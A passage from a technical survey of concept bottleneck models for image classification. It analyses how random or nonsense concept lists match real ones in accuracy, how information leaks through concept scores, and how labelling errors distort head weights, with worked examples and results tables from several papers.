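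In the L1 column, "feathers" has a weight of zero for "owl" and −0.9 for "cat". The "feathers" score still separates owls from cats as much as it did in the original column, but a reader who looked only at the owl's weight would wrongly conclude that the model ignores its feathers. The zero means that feathers count for an owl as they do for a typical class in this head, where three of the five classes are birds. Using α = 0.99 gives the same zeros here, because the L2 part is far too weak to move t away from the median.

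In a pure L1 head, no concept can have a positive weight in more than half of the classes. If one did, subtracting a small amount from its weight in every class would lower the penalty without changing any prediction. The same holds for negative weights. In a head for 200 bird species, "feathers" will therefore have a weight of zero for most species, even though feathers are a defining feature of birds. Adding or removing classes can also shift the median of a concept's weights across classes, which can make a zero weight nonzero without changing how the model distinguishes between two of the remaining species.

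A single class's weight can still be used to answer the model question, but only for that class's own score. The difference between two classes' weights for a concept doesn't depend on the shift. The "feathers" weight is 0.9 higher for "owl" than for "cat" in every column of the table, so raising the "feathers" score by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of an owl over a cat by e^0.9, or about 2.5.

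## Experiments that replace the concepts with random ones

Even after allowing for correlated concepts, a reader needs evidence that each score measures the concept it is named after. The usual evidence is accuracy. If a classifier recognises birds well from scores for "red head" and "thick beak", people infer that the scores contain some information about heads and beaks. An experiment can test this inference by replacing the concepts with nonsense ones, refitting the classifier and comparing the accuracy. If the accuracy is the same, it is not evidence that the classifier's decisions depend on the named concepts.

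Equal accuracy with random concepts doesn't show that the original scores were meaningless. A score for "red head" may track red heads well even if the model would have been just as accurate without it. The experiment removes one reason to believe an explanation but doesn't refute it.

### Random words and random letters

In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared real concepts with random ones on eight image datasets. (The paper also introduced LM4CV, the model whose classes all share one short concept list.) The real concepts were visual descriptions from GPT-3, and the random ones were phrases of one to five words drawn at random from the whole English vocabulary. CLIP scored each image against each phrase, and a linear head with no sparsity penalty predicted the class from these scores. The table gives the percentage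 of images classified correctly with 4 and with 512 concepts.

| Dataset | 4 random phrases | 4 GPT-3 phrases | 512 random phrases | 512 GPT-3 phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 2.4 | 13.0 | 64.8 | 67.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.3 | 60.3 | 92.8 | 93.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.2 | 16.1 | 77.4 | 77.6 |
| Cars | 5.1 | 13.4 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| ImageNet animals | 3.8 | 8.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 |

With 512 concepts, the largest difference between the real concepts and the random words is under three points, on the bird dataset. Results were similar on the other three datasets (flowers, food and pets), and on food the random words scored very slightly higher. On the bird dataset, cutting the list to 256 phrases lowered the random words' score only a little, but with 64 phrases they scored far lower than the real concepts.

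The advantage of the short GPT-3 lists over random words can't all be attributed to meaning, because Yan and colleagues chose those lists with a search that used the class labels. Eight phrases from this search classified 31.7% of the birds correctly, while eight phrases drawn uniformly from the same GPT-3 pool classified 7.0%. A fairer comparison would have run the same search over random words.

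Another experiment used similar phrases, each made of one to three random colours and the word "wings". These did better than random words when the list was short and worse when it was long. Colour helps identify a bird, but hundreds of phrases about wing colour mostly repeat the same few facts.

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random letters or unrelated words. One list had 2,500 strings of 5 to 14 random letters, such as "hboxpfschan", and another had words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law. On ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, models with either list classified over 85% of pictures correctly, while a linear classifier on the backbone's raw features reached 91.3%. In one example, the five leading concepts are "jurisprudentes", "fifth", "record", "links" and "handle". This list may be an entirely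 correct account of how the model reached its output, since the head did add up those contributions, but it is useless as an explanation of the picture.

### Why nonsense works

In most label-free models, both the scoring step and the head are linear. Write a for the d features that the backbone computes for a picture, V for the matrix that turns them into K concept scores, and W for the head's weights. The class scores are then

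$$s = Wz + b = W(Va) + b = (WV)\,a + b$$

The product WV is a single matrix that acts directly on the features. The concept names affect only V, so if the head can reach the same product with a different V by changing W, it will make the same predictions with a different list of names. Standardising the scores doesn't prevent this, because that step is linear too.

Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem and conclude that such a model's behaviour is independent of the concept set, which is too strong. With K concepts, every class score is a combination of K fixed directions among the features, so a short list restricts the model severely. A list of wing colours also restricts it if their directions nearly coincide. The head needs enough directions that differ from one another, whether or not they correspond to meaningful concepts.

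Yan and colleagues suggest that random words work because CLIP places them at nearly right angles to each other, and projecting a picture onto d perpendicular directions preserves all its information. But the directions only need to be linearly independent, provided that no penalty discourages the large weights needed to separate directions that lie close together.

### How fast the error falls

Srivastava and colleagues proved how well random concepts can imitate a classifier. They start from any linear function of the features, w·a + b, which could be one class score of an ordinary classifier. They then draw every entry of V independently from a standard normal distribution and choose the best weights on the resulting scores. The expected squared error of the imitation satisfies

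$$E(K)\le \sigma^2_{\max}\Big(1-\frac{K}{d}\Big)\lVert w\rVert^2 \ \text{ for } K<d, \qquad E(K)=0 \ \text{ for } K\ge d$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\max}$ is the variance of the features along the direction in which they vary most. The proof for K < d has four steps.

1. The head's constant can absorb any difference in averages. If u contains the weights on the random scores, the error that remains is the variance of (w − Vᵀu)·a.
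2. This variance is at most $\sigma^2_{\max}$ times the squared length of w − Vᵀu.
3. As u varies, Vᵀu runs through every combination of the K random directions, which together form a K-dimensional subspace. The best u reproduces the part of w inside the subspace and leaves the part outside it.
4. A random subspace has no preferred orientation, so on average each of the d dimensions holds 1/d of the squared length of w. The K dimensions inside the subspace account for K/d of it, which leaves 1 − K/d.

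Once K reaches d, the random directions span the whole space with probability 1, so the head can match any linear classifier exactly.

For a backbone with 512 features, the bound leaves 87.5% of the squared length unexplained with 64 random concepts, 50% with 256 and none with 512. The first and last figures fit the results for random words on the birds, but the 50% looks too high, because 256 random words did nearly as well as 512. The bound is exact only when the features vary equally in all directions. Real features vary much more in some directions than in others, and those directions dominate every random score. If they also separate the classes, far fewer random scores than features are enough.

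In *Concept Flow Models* (2026), an ordinary concept model reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with only 64 random concepts, and it approached the accuracy of a linear classifier on CLIP's features as the number of concepts grew towards d. The paper proposes a different design, which divides the concepts among the branch points of a hierarchy of decisions. With 64 random concepts in total, that design reached only 75%, and removing branch points raised its accuracy. Schmalwasser and colleagues likewise found that learned concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random directions in post-hoc models.

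### More concepts than features

When K exceeds d, many different sets of weights give identical predictions. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, $a_1$ and $a_2$, each with a variance of 1, and three concepts, with scores of $a_1$ for "long tail", $a_2$ for "red wings" and $0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2$ for "hooked beak". The weights in every row of the table then give the same class score, $1.2a_1 + 0.8a_2$, for every possible picture.

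| Choice of weights | "long tail" | "red wings" | "hooked beak" | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without "hooked beak" | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Smallest L1 penalty | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.36 |
| Smallest L2 penalty | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 1.73 | 1.16 |
| Without "long tail" | 0 | −0.80 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 4.64 |

The weight on red wings is positive in two rows, negative in another, and zero in the row with the smallest L1 penalty. No two of these concepts are duplicates, and more pictures would not help to choose between the rows, because the rows agree on every picture. Only the penalty distinguishes them, so the weights reflect the designer's preference for small absolute weights as well as the data.

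Label-free CBM's ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts over 2,048 backbone features, so the weights for each class can be changed in at least 4,505 − 2,048 = 2,457 independent ways without changing any prediction. Except in special cases, the weight of any one concept could be set to any value if others were adjusted to compensate. LaBo's usual setting of 50 phrases per class gives 10,000 concepts for the bird dataset, which is also far more than the number of CLIP features. Label-free CBM's bird model is not affected, because its roughly 210 concepts are fewer than the backbone's 512 features.

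For very sparse heads, the problem is less severe than one would expect from the figure of 2,457. Suppose every set of 2,048 concepts has linearly independent directions, as random directions would. Then any change that leaves a class score exactly the same must alter at least 2,049 weights. Two heads with 35 nonzero weights for a class can differ in at most 70, so they can't produce exactly the same score unless their weights are identical. Among sufficiently sparse heads, exact scores therefore determine the weights. But when concepts are correlated, many different sparse heads can produce nearly the same scores.

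### Sparsity as a remedy

Srivastava and colleagues took their theorem as a reason to limit the number of effective concepts. But the theorem doesn't cover that case, because its K is the number of concepts in the whole layer, not the few that a class uses. Training a sparse head can pick out, from thousands of random scores, the five that suit a class best. Among 4,096 random directions, the best one typically captures more than ten times as much of w's squared length as an average one. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether a limit of five weights stops random concepts from working well.

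The paper includes such a baseline, in which the scoring step uses random numbers instead of trained ones. In each cell of the table, the first figure is accuracy at an NEC of 5, and the second is the average accuracy over NEC levels 10 to 30, recalculated as before.

| Backbone | Dataset | Number of random scores | Random concepts | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 67.6 / 79.4 | 84.1 / 85.7 |
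| CLIP | CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 29.5 / 50.7 | 56.5 / 63.4 |
| CLIP | Birds | 512 | 25.4 / 43.1 | 31.4 / 57.0 |
| CLIP | ImageNet | 4,096 | 18.0 / 43.9 | 52.9 / 64.1 |
| Trained on the 200 species | Birds | 512 | 68.9 / 74.3 | 53.5 / 72.2 |
| Trained on ImageNet | ImageNet | 4,096 | 41.5 / 66.1 | 60.3 / 69.4 |

Limiting each class to five weights works fairly well with CLIP. On ImageNet, it reduces the accuracy of random concepts to 18.04%, nearly 35 points below Label-free CBM's 53%. Some leakage remains, since 18.04% is still about 180 times the accuracy of guessing, but the 53% is now some evidence in favour of the trained concepts.

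Limiting the number of weights controls leakage much less well when the backbone was trained on the same classes. On ImageNet, random concepts come within about three points of Label-free CBM once the head has 10 to 30 weights per class. On the bird dataset, random concepts beat Label-free CBM at every budget in the table, by 68.91% to 53.51% at an NEC of 5. The bird result contradicts the conclusion Srivastava and colleagues draw from their baseline, that an NEC of 5 keeps leakage under control.

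It is easier to explain why random concepts beat the real ones on birds than why they do so well at all. The random layer offers 512 scores, while Label-free CBM offers only about 210, many of them correlated, so the classifier has a much better choice of five for each class. LM4CV illustrates how much this choice matters. Its named concepts did worse than random ones at an NEC of 5 on all four CLIP datasets because every class had to use the same five scores.

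A longer list can't be the whole explanation, because 512 random scores reached only 25.4% on the birds with CLIP. The comparison isn't perfect, since this CLIP network has 1,024 features and 512 random scores lose some of the information in them, while the bird network has only 512 features. But on ImageNet the random scores outnumber the features of both backbones, and the backbone trained on ImageNet still reaches more than twice the accuracy of the other.

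The more likely cause is that a network trained to recognise 200 species tends to give all pictures of one species similar features. A random score is then nearly constant within a species and differs between species. Each score is highest for one species and lowest for another, so 512 scores have 1,024 extremes, about five per species. An NEC of 5 allows 1,000 weights, almost enough to use each extreme once. The head could therefore recognise many species by the few random scores on which they are extreme, without any of those scores describing a visible property.

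This account is speculative. The same count gives about eight extreme positions per class on ImageNet, where random concepts did considerably worse, so the account also requires the bird clusters to be tighter or better separated than the ImageNet ones. Some indirect evidence suggests that they are. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* decomposed the backbones' features into recurring patterns and found, on average, about 8 active patterns per bird picture and about 39 per ImageNet picture. The decompositions preserved most of each network's accuracy, but they used different settings, so the comparison is rough.

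If the explanation is right, the benchmark is part of the problem, because a backbone trained on the task already separates the classes, and nearly any set of scores computed from it will contain enough information to identify the class. Accuracy on such a backbone should therefore be compared with that of random scores at the same NEC, rather than with guessing. By that standard, VLG-CBM's 75.8% accuracy on the birds is an improvement of seven points.

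### A nonlinear scoring step

Tapli and colleagues tried a different remedy. Their scoring step has two linear layers separated by a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The scoring step is trained to reproduce the scores that a vision-language model gives each picture, and a separate linear head then predicts the class. They argue that the ReLU prevents the scoring step and the head from multiplying into one matrix, so predictions have to pass through the concepts.

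They compared relevant concepts from GPT-3 with random strings on ImageNet100, over ten runs. Without the ReLU, the choice of list made almost no difference to accuracy. With the ReLU, accuracy was roughly 25 points lower for the random strings and varied more from run to run. They found the same pattern on photographs of scenes. The ReLU at least makes accuracy sensitive to the concept list, which is an improvement on the linear version.

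The algebra supports less than the paper claims. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the two layers of the scoring step, the class scores are

$$s = W V_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(V_1 a) + b$$

The shortcut remains after the ReLU is added, but one layer later, because W and $V_2$ still multiply into one matrix. The head can therefore act as a linear classifier on the hidden layer (the ReLU's outputs), and with enough concepts it can reproduce any such classifier.

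The 25-point drop needs another explanation, and the most likely one is the effect of the target scores on training. The hidden layer learns whatever helps to reproduce those scores. To reproduce scores for "wing" or "wheel", it has to keep information that also separates the classes, while scores for random strings may require much less of that information. If so, the result reflects how useful the targets are for training and doesn't show that decisions pass through the named concepts. The model with relevant concepts classified about 85% of pictures correctly, so the model with random strings still classified around 60% correctly, with 100 classes to choose from.

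Adding the ReLU also lowered accuracy with relevant concepts from 88.0% to 82.3%. Tapli and colleagues recovered some of the loss by training the head to imitate the class scores of a linear classifier on the raw features, which raised accuracy to 85.6%. This training could work against the purpose of the ReLU, because it rewards the head for recovering any information in the raw features, whether or not it comes through the named concepts. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that models trained this way still need to be checked for leakage.

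It is also unclear how sparse these heads were. The training objective includes L1 and L2 penalties, but its coefficient λ sets only the balance between the two, and the paper reports neither the value of λ nor the number of nonzero weights. The paper also used the Adam optimiser instead of a solver such as GLM-SAGA, which sets weights exactly to zero. So the heads reached over 85% accuracy with random strings at an unknown density, which doesn't show that a head with five weights per class could do the same. The ImageNet figures in the table above suggest that it would do much worse.

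### Checking a concept list before training

Both remedies apply to the model, but Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to reject a bad concept list before fitting a model. For each picture, they take the 100 highest standardised scores, convert them to probabilities $p_j$ with softmax, and compute the entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$. A low entropy means that a few concepts stand out. The maximum is ln 100, or about 4.61, when all 100 probabilities are equal.

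With SAIL, the main vision-language model in the paper, the measure separates the lists on ImageNet100. Average entropy is 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law terms and 4.57 for random strings. With CLIP, which most label-free models rely on, the figures are 4.479, 4.480 and 4.555, so relevant concepts and Roman law terms score almost the same. On the bird dataset, CLIP gives Roman law terms a lower, and therefore better, entropy (4.42) than the attributes people chose to describe birds (4.46). The paper describes the separation as consistent across models and datasets, but its CLIP figures don't support this. Low entropy also doesn't rule out leakage, because entropy depends only on how the scores are spread, not on what they measure.

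### Random words in a labelling pipeline

Random projections are a useful baseline for a layer that learns nothing about the classes, but they can miss leakage that enters through the training labels. To detect that leakage, a researcher has to keep the whole training procedure and replace only the concept names.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* replaced every concept in VLG-CBM with "bird" followed by a random word of three to eight letters, as in "bird pizza". VLG-CBM's detector looks in each picture only for the concepts proposed for that picture's class, and the prefix was added so that it would find something in at least some pictures. Each random phrase stayed assigned to the same species as the concept it replaced, and the rest of the official code ran unchanged. The model still came close to the original network's accuracy at an NCC of about 1.5.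 The appendix shows pictures that the model classified correctly using one or two random concepts.

Suppose "bird pizza" replaces a concept for the cardinal, and the training set has 6,000 pictures of birds, 30 of them cardinals. The detector searches only the cardinal pictures for a bird pizza and draws a box in 20 of them. The other 5,970 pictures are labelled "no" without a search. Since all 20 positive labels are on cardinals, the scoring step will do well by learning to recognise cardinals, which the backbone can already distinguish from other birds. The "bird pizza" score then works as a cardinal score, and the classifier needs only one weight on it to identify the species.

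The detector makes this worse because it reports attributes so readily. Srivastava and colleagues compared its boxes with human labels for real bird attributes. At their confidence threshold, it found 97% of the attributes that were present, but 28% of its detections were of attributes that the human labels didn't record. Some of these mismatches may be errors in the human labels, which are known to be noisy. Still, with such a permissive detector, the species are separated mostly by the rule about where it is applied.

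When the detector had to search every picture for every phrase, accuracy with random words dropped substantially. Real concepts did only slightly better than random ones, and only at a low NCC. Because of the leakage, *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* calls the version with class-specific searches "effectively a black-box". That seems too harsh as a general verdict, because a box drawn around a real red head still gives the scoring step some information about red heads, and the experiment doesn't show how much of that information the scoring step uses.

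The paper also ran this control on its own model, M-CBM. M-CBM's labelling model normally receives example images of each concept, but in this test it received only the random word, because the images could have revealed the original concept. M-CBM was clearly more accurate with real concepts than with random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but about equally accurate with either at an NCC of 10 or more. Even at the lowest NCC settings, accuracy with random words was far above chance, and the paper acknowledges that limiting the number of contributing concepts doesn't eliminate leakage.

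## Tests against known concept labels

The random-name experiments test a whole model at once. When people have labelled the concepts in the images, researchers can check each concept score against those labels.

The first studies of leakage date from 2021 and 2022. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) found with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels a network responds to, that a model can predict a concept accurately while relying on parts of the picture that don't show it. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) describes the remedies that followed. Margeloiu and colleagues advised fitting the head on true yes-or-no labels, separately from the scoring step. Havasi and colleagues (2022) added a separate channel for the missing information so that the concept scores would not have to carry it. Mahinpei and colleagues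 had found some leakage even after rounding scores to yes or no, because a head fitted on rounded scores can still use their errors. For example, if a model wrongly reports a red head mostly on woodpeckers, its mistakes help to identify woodpeckers.

### Two leakage scores

Parisini and colleagues turned the idea into numbers with mutual information. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits, and the mutual information I(a, b) is the drop in uncertainty about b once a is known. Write $c_i$ for the true label of concept i, $\hat c_i$ for its score and y for the class. The concepts-task leakage of concept i is

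$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i,y)-I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}\Big)$$

Suppose 80 photographs show 40 woodpeckers and 40 other birds, and a model scores them for "red head" as follows.

| Photographs | Number | True label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker with a red head | 30 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Other bird with a red head | 10 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Woodpecker without one | 10 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Other bird without one | 30 | 0 | 0.1 |

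With a cutoff of 0.5, the score matches the true concept label every time. But the true label provides only 0.19 bits of information about the class, while the score determines the class completely and so provides 1 bit. The concepts-task leakage is the difference, 0.81.

A linear head can't use all of this from one score. Its best cutoff gets 87.5% of the classes right, compared with 75% using the true label. Adding a clean score for "red crown", equal to the true label in every row, lets the head separate the classes perfectly. Weights of 1 for "red head" and −0.6 for "red crown" give every woodpecker 0.3 and every other bird 0.1. "Red crown" is now a suppressor, and its weight is negative even though red crowns are three times as common on the woodpeckers.

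Interconcept leakage compares two scores with each other. It uses a normalised mutual information, $R(a,b)=I(a,b)/\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}$, which is 0 for unrelated quantities and 1 for identical ones:

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij}=\max\big(0,\ R(\hat c_i,\hat c_j)-R(c_i,c_j)\big)$$

If 50 of 100 photographs contain sky, and 25 of those 50 contain clouds, the true labels have a normalised mutual information of 0.35. If a model predicts clouds whenever it predicts sky, and only then, its predictions have a normalised mutual information of 1. The interconcept leakage is the difference, 0.65.

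To validate the two scores, Parisini and colleagues compared them with the effect of correcting concepts. They replaced all the predicted concept values with the true ones, measured the head's accuracy, and subtracted it from the accuracy of a second head trained on the true values. Two linear heads with the same weights and constants would show no difference. A large difference therefore means that the heads differ, but it doesn't identify the concepts responsible.

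Ordinary accuracy can miss this. Two of their models for pictures of simple 3D shapes both got nearly every concept and class right. When given true concept values, one matched the accuracy of the head trained on true labels, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. Both leakage scores reflected the difference. Across eight experimental settings, the correlation with this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for concepts-task leakage and from 0.41 to 0.86 for interconcept leakage. The 0.49 came from photographs of skin lesions, where concepts-task leakage accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the shortfall.

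The same study tested possible causes of leakage, mostly by training the scoring step and the head together. Leakage was higher when training put little emphasis on concept accuracy, but more emphasis never eliminated it. Deleting part of the concept list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear head for a task whose true rule was nonlinear increased it in 7 of 9. Choosing a linear head for its readable weights can therefore increase leakage in the scores, at least when the class labels influence the scoring step.

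### Leakage beyond the true concepts

Concepts-task leakage compares how much information the score and the true label carry about the class, so it can miss a score that carries the same amount of a different kind of information. Suppose the "red head" score is a yes-or-no detector of tree trunks that matches the class in 75% of photographs, as often as the true label does. Its concepts-task leakage is zero, even though it is unrelated to red heads apart from this shared link to the class.

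The measure of Makonnen and colleagues would catch this, because it counts only what the scores add once the true labels are known:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

Here c and $\hat c$ stand for all the concepts together. For the tree-trunk score, the result is 0.811 − 0.668 = 0.14 bits. Concept accuracy would also suggest a problem, since this score agrees with the true label in only 62.5% of the photographs. The measure gives one number for the whole model, so it doesn't identify which concept is leaking.

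Nobody can read these entropies off real data, so Makonnen and colleagues trained two classifiers, one on the true concepts and one on the true concepts plus the scores, and used their average prediction losses instead. An imperfect classifier has a loss above the true entropy, which makes the estimate

$$\text{true leakage}+e_{c}-e_{\hat c,c}$$

where each e is the excess loss of one classifier. The second classifier has twice as many inputs and can easily overfit more. With a true leakage of 0.14 and excesses of 0.02 and 0.20, the estimate would be −0.04, although leakage can't be negative.

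Negative estimates occurred in their experiments. They generated artificial data in which the true concepts depended on some of the input features, while the remaining features leaked into the scores. Assigning more features to the concepts left fewer to leak, so the estimate should have fallen. They tried 30 such settings with 500 to 10,000 examples, 50 or 200 concepts and three kinds of classifier. The estimate fell most consistently with XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another. A small neural network did reasonably well when there was little noise. Random forests, which average many separate trees, often gave negative estimates, and sometimes their estimates hardly changed with the amount of leakage.

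The experiments checked the direction of the estimates but not their size. Estimates for two concept models can be meaningfully compared if they come from the same kind of classifier on similar data, but a single estimate, such as 0.3, means little unless the reader knows the classifier and data.

### Label-free models against human labels

Parisini and colleagues expected label-free models to leak too, but did not measure them. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, did so on three datasets with known labels, and gave every model the datasets' own concept list. They ranked the concepts by the correlation of their true labels with the class, weakest first. Then they trained two linear classifiers on the first ℓ concepts, one using true labels and the other using predicted scores, for every ℓ from 1 to the full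 number k. The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, give the measure

$$\mathrm{LEAK}=\frac{\frac1k\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max\big(F_1^{\text{pred}}(\ell)-F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell),\,0\big)}{1-\frac1k\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell)}$$

Suppose the true labels for three concepts give 0.40, 0.50 and 0.90, and the predicted scores give 0.60, 0.75 and 0.85. The gaps are 0.20, 0.25 and −0.05, and the negative gap counts as zero. Their average is 0.15, the denominator is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, and LEAK is 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375. The idea is that concepts weakly related to the class should predict it badly, so scores that predict it well must contain other information.

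Each cell of the table gives the full model's F1 on the class, then LEAK. The task in the first dataset is to predict whether a computer-generated scene contains a red pill, and in the second it is to predict a celebrity's recorded gender.

| Model | Shapes | Celebrities | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM trained on human labels | 0.99 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.10 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.01 |
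| Label-free CBM | 0.96 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.02 |

The first row shows that human labels don't prevent leakage. No model does well everywhere. VLG-CBM leaks least on the shapes, but it can barely do the task there, and it leaks most on the celebrities.

A low LEAK is easy to get on the bird data, so the bird column is less reassuring than it looks. Parisini and colleagues found that a head trained on the true bird attributes reaches 100% accuracy, which leaves predicted scores little room to do better than the true labels. LEAK can also be low because the scores are bad. On a measure of how well the scores rank pictures by concept, Label-free CBM got 0.25 on the birds and the CBM with human labels got 0.91. (Debole and colleagues call this measure AUC, but guessing normally gives an AUC of 0.5, so their scale is probably different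 and only the order of the two results is safe to use.) Even so, Label-free CBM almost matched the other model's F1 on the classes.

### Training pictures from somewhere else

Schmalwasser and colleagues asked whether the scoring step learns the right concepts, leaving leakage aside. They call the step faithful if it has the lowest possible expected error against the true labels on the pictures the classifier will be given. Their main test used artificial pictures of single objects in 36 classes, each defined by a shape, a colour and a texture.

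They gave each set of concept scores to two heads, one fitted on the scores and one that applied the correct rule from concepts to classes. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first two rows are Post-hoc CBMs, the next three are Label-free CBMs, and the last is VLG-CBM. DINOv3 is another image model that can match pictures with text.

| Concept labels for training | Concept accuracy | Fitted head | Correct rule |
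|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The fitted head is nearly perfect in every row, while the correct rule sometimes does hardly better than guessing (2.8%). Where the correct rule fails, the fitted head must be using a different one. Even if its weights look sensible, it would be wrong to conclude from them that the model recognises a red striped square by its redness, stripes and shape.

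The second row shows the effect of covariate shift, where the pictures change but the meaning of a concept such as "striped" does not. Training on two collections of more similar pictures, each with several objects, let the correct rule reach 99% and 85%.

To predict the damage, Schmalwasser and colleagues borrowed a bound from the theory of domain adaptation. Leaving out two terms that they treat as constant or negligible, it reads

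$$\text{error on the task}\ \le\ \text{error on the training pictures}+\tfrac12\hat d,\qquad \hat d\approx 2(1-2\epsilon)$$

Here ε is the error rate of a simple classifier that uses the backbone's features to tell the two collections apart. If the classifier can only guess, ε is 0.5 and the penalty is zero. If it is wrong 5% of the time, the penalty is 0.9, which is nearly useless as a limit because the error can't exceed 1 anyway. But the measure ranks collections well. Its correlation with the actual errors was above 0.9 in comparisons among the four sets of pictures. A designer can therefore use it to choose between collections without concept labels from the task, though four related sets of artificial pictures are a narrow test.

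### Systematic labelling errors

Labelling the task's own pictures with CLIP or a detector avoids the shift, but the labels contain errors. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the damage depends on whether the errors are related to the backbone's features. For a least-squares scoring step the result has a simple form. If a is the vector of features and δ the error in a picture's label, the direction that the scoring step learns is

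$$v_{\text{learned}}=v_{\text{true}}+\big(E[aa^\top]\big)^{-1}E[a\,\delta]$$

The added term is what a regression would learn if it tried to predict the labelling errors from the features. Errors that the features can't predict add nothing. This is why the model in the third row of the table survives having a quarter of its labels flipped at random. (Strictly, such flips do depend on the concept, because only a present concept can go missing. They shrink its score towards the middle, but they don't mix in any other concept.)

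Always marking "clouds" wherever there is sky is different, because the features can easily predict which pictures contain sky. Schmalwasser and colleagues use this pair as an illustration, not as a measured result, but its effect on the head's weights is simple to work out. Of the 100 photographs from before, 50 contain sky, and 25 of those have clouds. The calculation assumes that the class is "rain", which occurs exactly when there are clouds, that the features represent sky and clouds perfectly, and that the head is fitted by least squares with a negligible penalty.

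| Labelling error | Learned "clouds" score | Weight for "clouds" | Weight for "sky" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | clouds | 1 | 0 |
| "Clouds" added to a random half of the clear skies | ½ clouds + ½ sky | 2 | −1 |
| "Clouds" added to every clear sky | sky | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the head recovers "clouds" by doubling the mixed score and subtracting the sky score. Its predictions are perfect, but "sky" seems to be evidence against rain. The usual checks of the mixed score would not reveal a problem, because photographs with clouds score 1, those with a clear sky 0.5 and all others 0, so every cloudy photograph still ranks above the rest.

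In the third row, the two scores are identical, so the head can no longer distinguish clear skies from cloudy ones, and even a tiny L2 penalty splits the remaining weight equally between them. The weight on "sky" has gone from 0 to −1 to 0.25, although what rain depends on hasn't changed. A reader can't correct for this without knowing what errors the labelling model makes.

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring how systematic a labeller is by the average absolute correlation between its errors and the features. They prefer Grounding DINO because its correlation is 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. But the correct rule gave the opposite order, with 4%, 54% and 78% respectively. Grounding DINO also has the highest concept accuracy, probably because most concepts are absent from any one picture and it seldom labels one as present. The correlation may separate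 systematic errors from random ones well, as it did in their comparison with random flips, but differences this small are a poor reason to choose a labeller. All three models learned from natural photographs, so they may also do worse on geometric shapes than on the images most people want to classify.

### Benchmarks with a known rule

Few studies seem to report the weights of a head fitted on true labels alongside those of a head fitted on predicted scores; most compare accuracies instead. The closest comparison is Espinosa Zarlenga's bird experiment, described earlier, in which a deliberately leaky model and a head trained on true labels gave largely the same top concepts for each species. The scoring step in that model was trained on human labels, so we can't assume the same holds for scores from CLIP.

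Artificial data also allows such tests, because the designer chooses the rule. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generate pictures of robots whose body parts determine which of two types they belong to. A CBM given the concepts of the true rule classified 84.5% of robots correctly, and 92.0% after the experimenters corrected its concepts. A Label-free CBM with labels from CLIP fell from 71.9% to 53.6% after the same corrections, which is little better than a random guess between the two types.

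Skirzyński and colleagues attribute this to leakage. As a check, they rounded each of the model's scores, so that 0.8 became 1 and 0.3 became 0. This left the model's yes-or-no answer for every concept unchanged, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the head must have depended on the exact scores. Some of that dependence could be legitimate, since rounding also removes information about how sure the model was. But that can't explain why accuracy was so low with the true concept values, which involve no uncertainty.

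One of their experiments tested the weight on having knees. In the true rule, knees count against one type of robot, so the weight should be negative, but the scoring step detected knees no better than guessing. When the experimenters forbade a negative weight, the fitted weight became zero. The model was then more accurate than the version with a negative weight when both used predicted concepts, but less accurate when all the concepts were corrected. The zero weight reflects how poorly the model detects knees, but a reader could easily take it to mean that knees are irrelevant to the robot's type.

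### Sparsity and correct concepts

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, tested whether sparser explanations contain more correct concepts, using birds with 312 labelled attributes and scenes with 102. They made the set of concepts used for each image sparse, rather than the head's weights. Every concept has a gate, which the model opens or closes for each image, and they compared three ways of keeping most gates closed. The first is an L1 penalty on the gates. The second, L0, penalises the number of open gates through a smooth approximation. The third treats each gate as a Bernoulli variable, which is open with a learned probability.

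The paper's Clarity measure combines three quantities, each between 0 and 1. S is the share of closed gates, P is the share of open gates whose concept is truly present, and A is classification accuracy.

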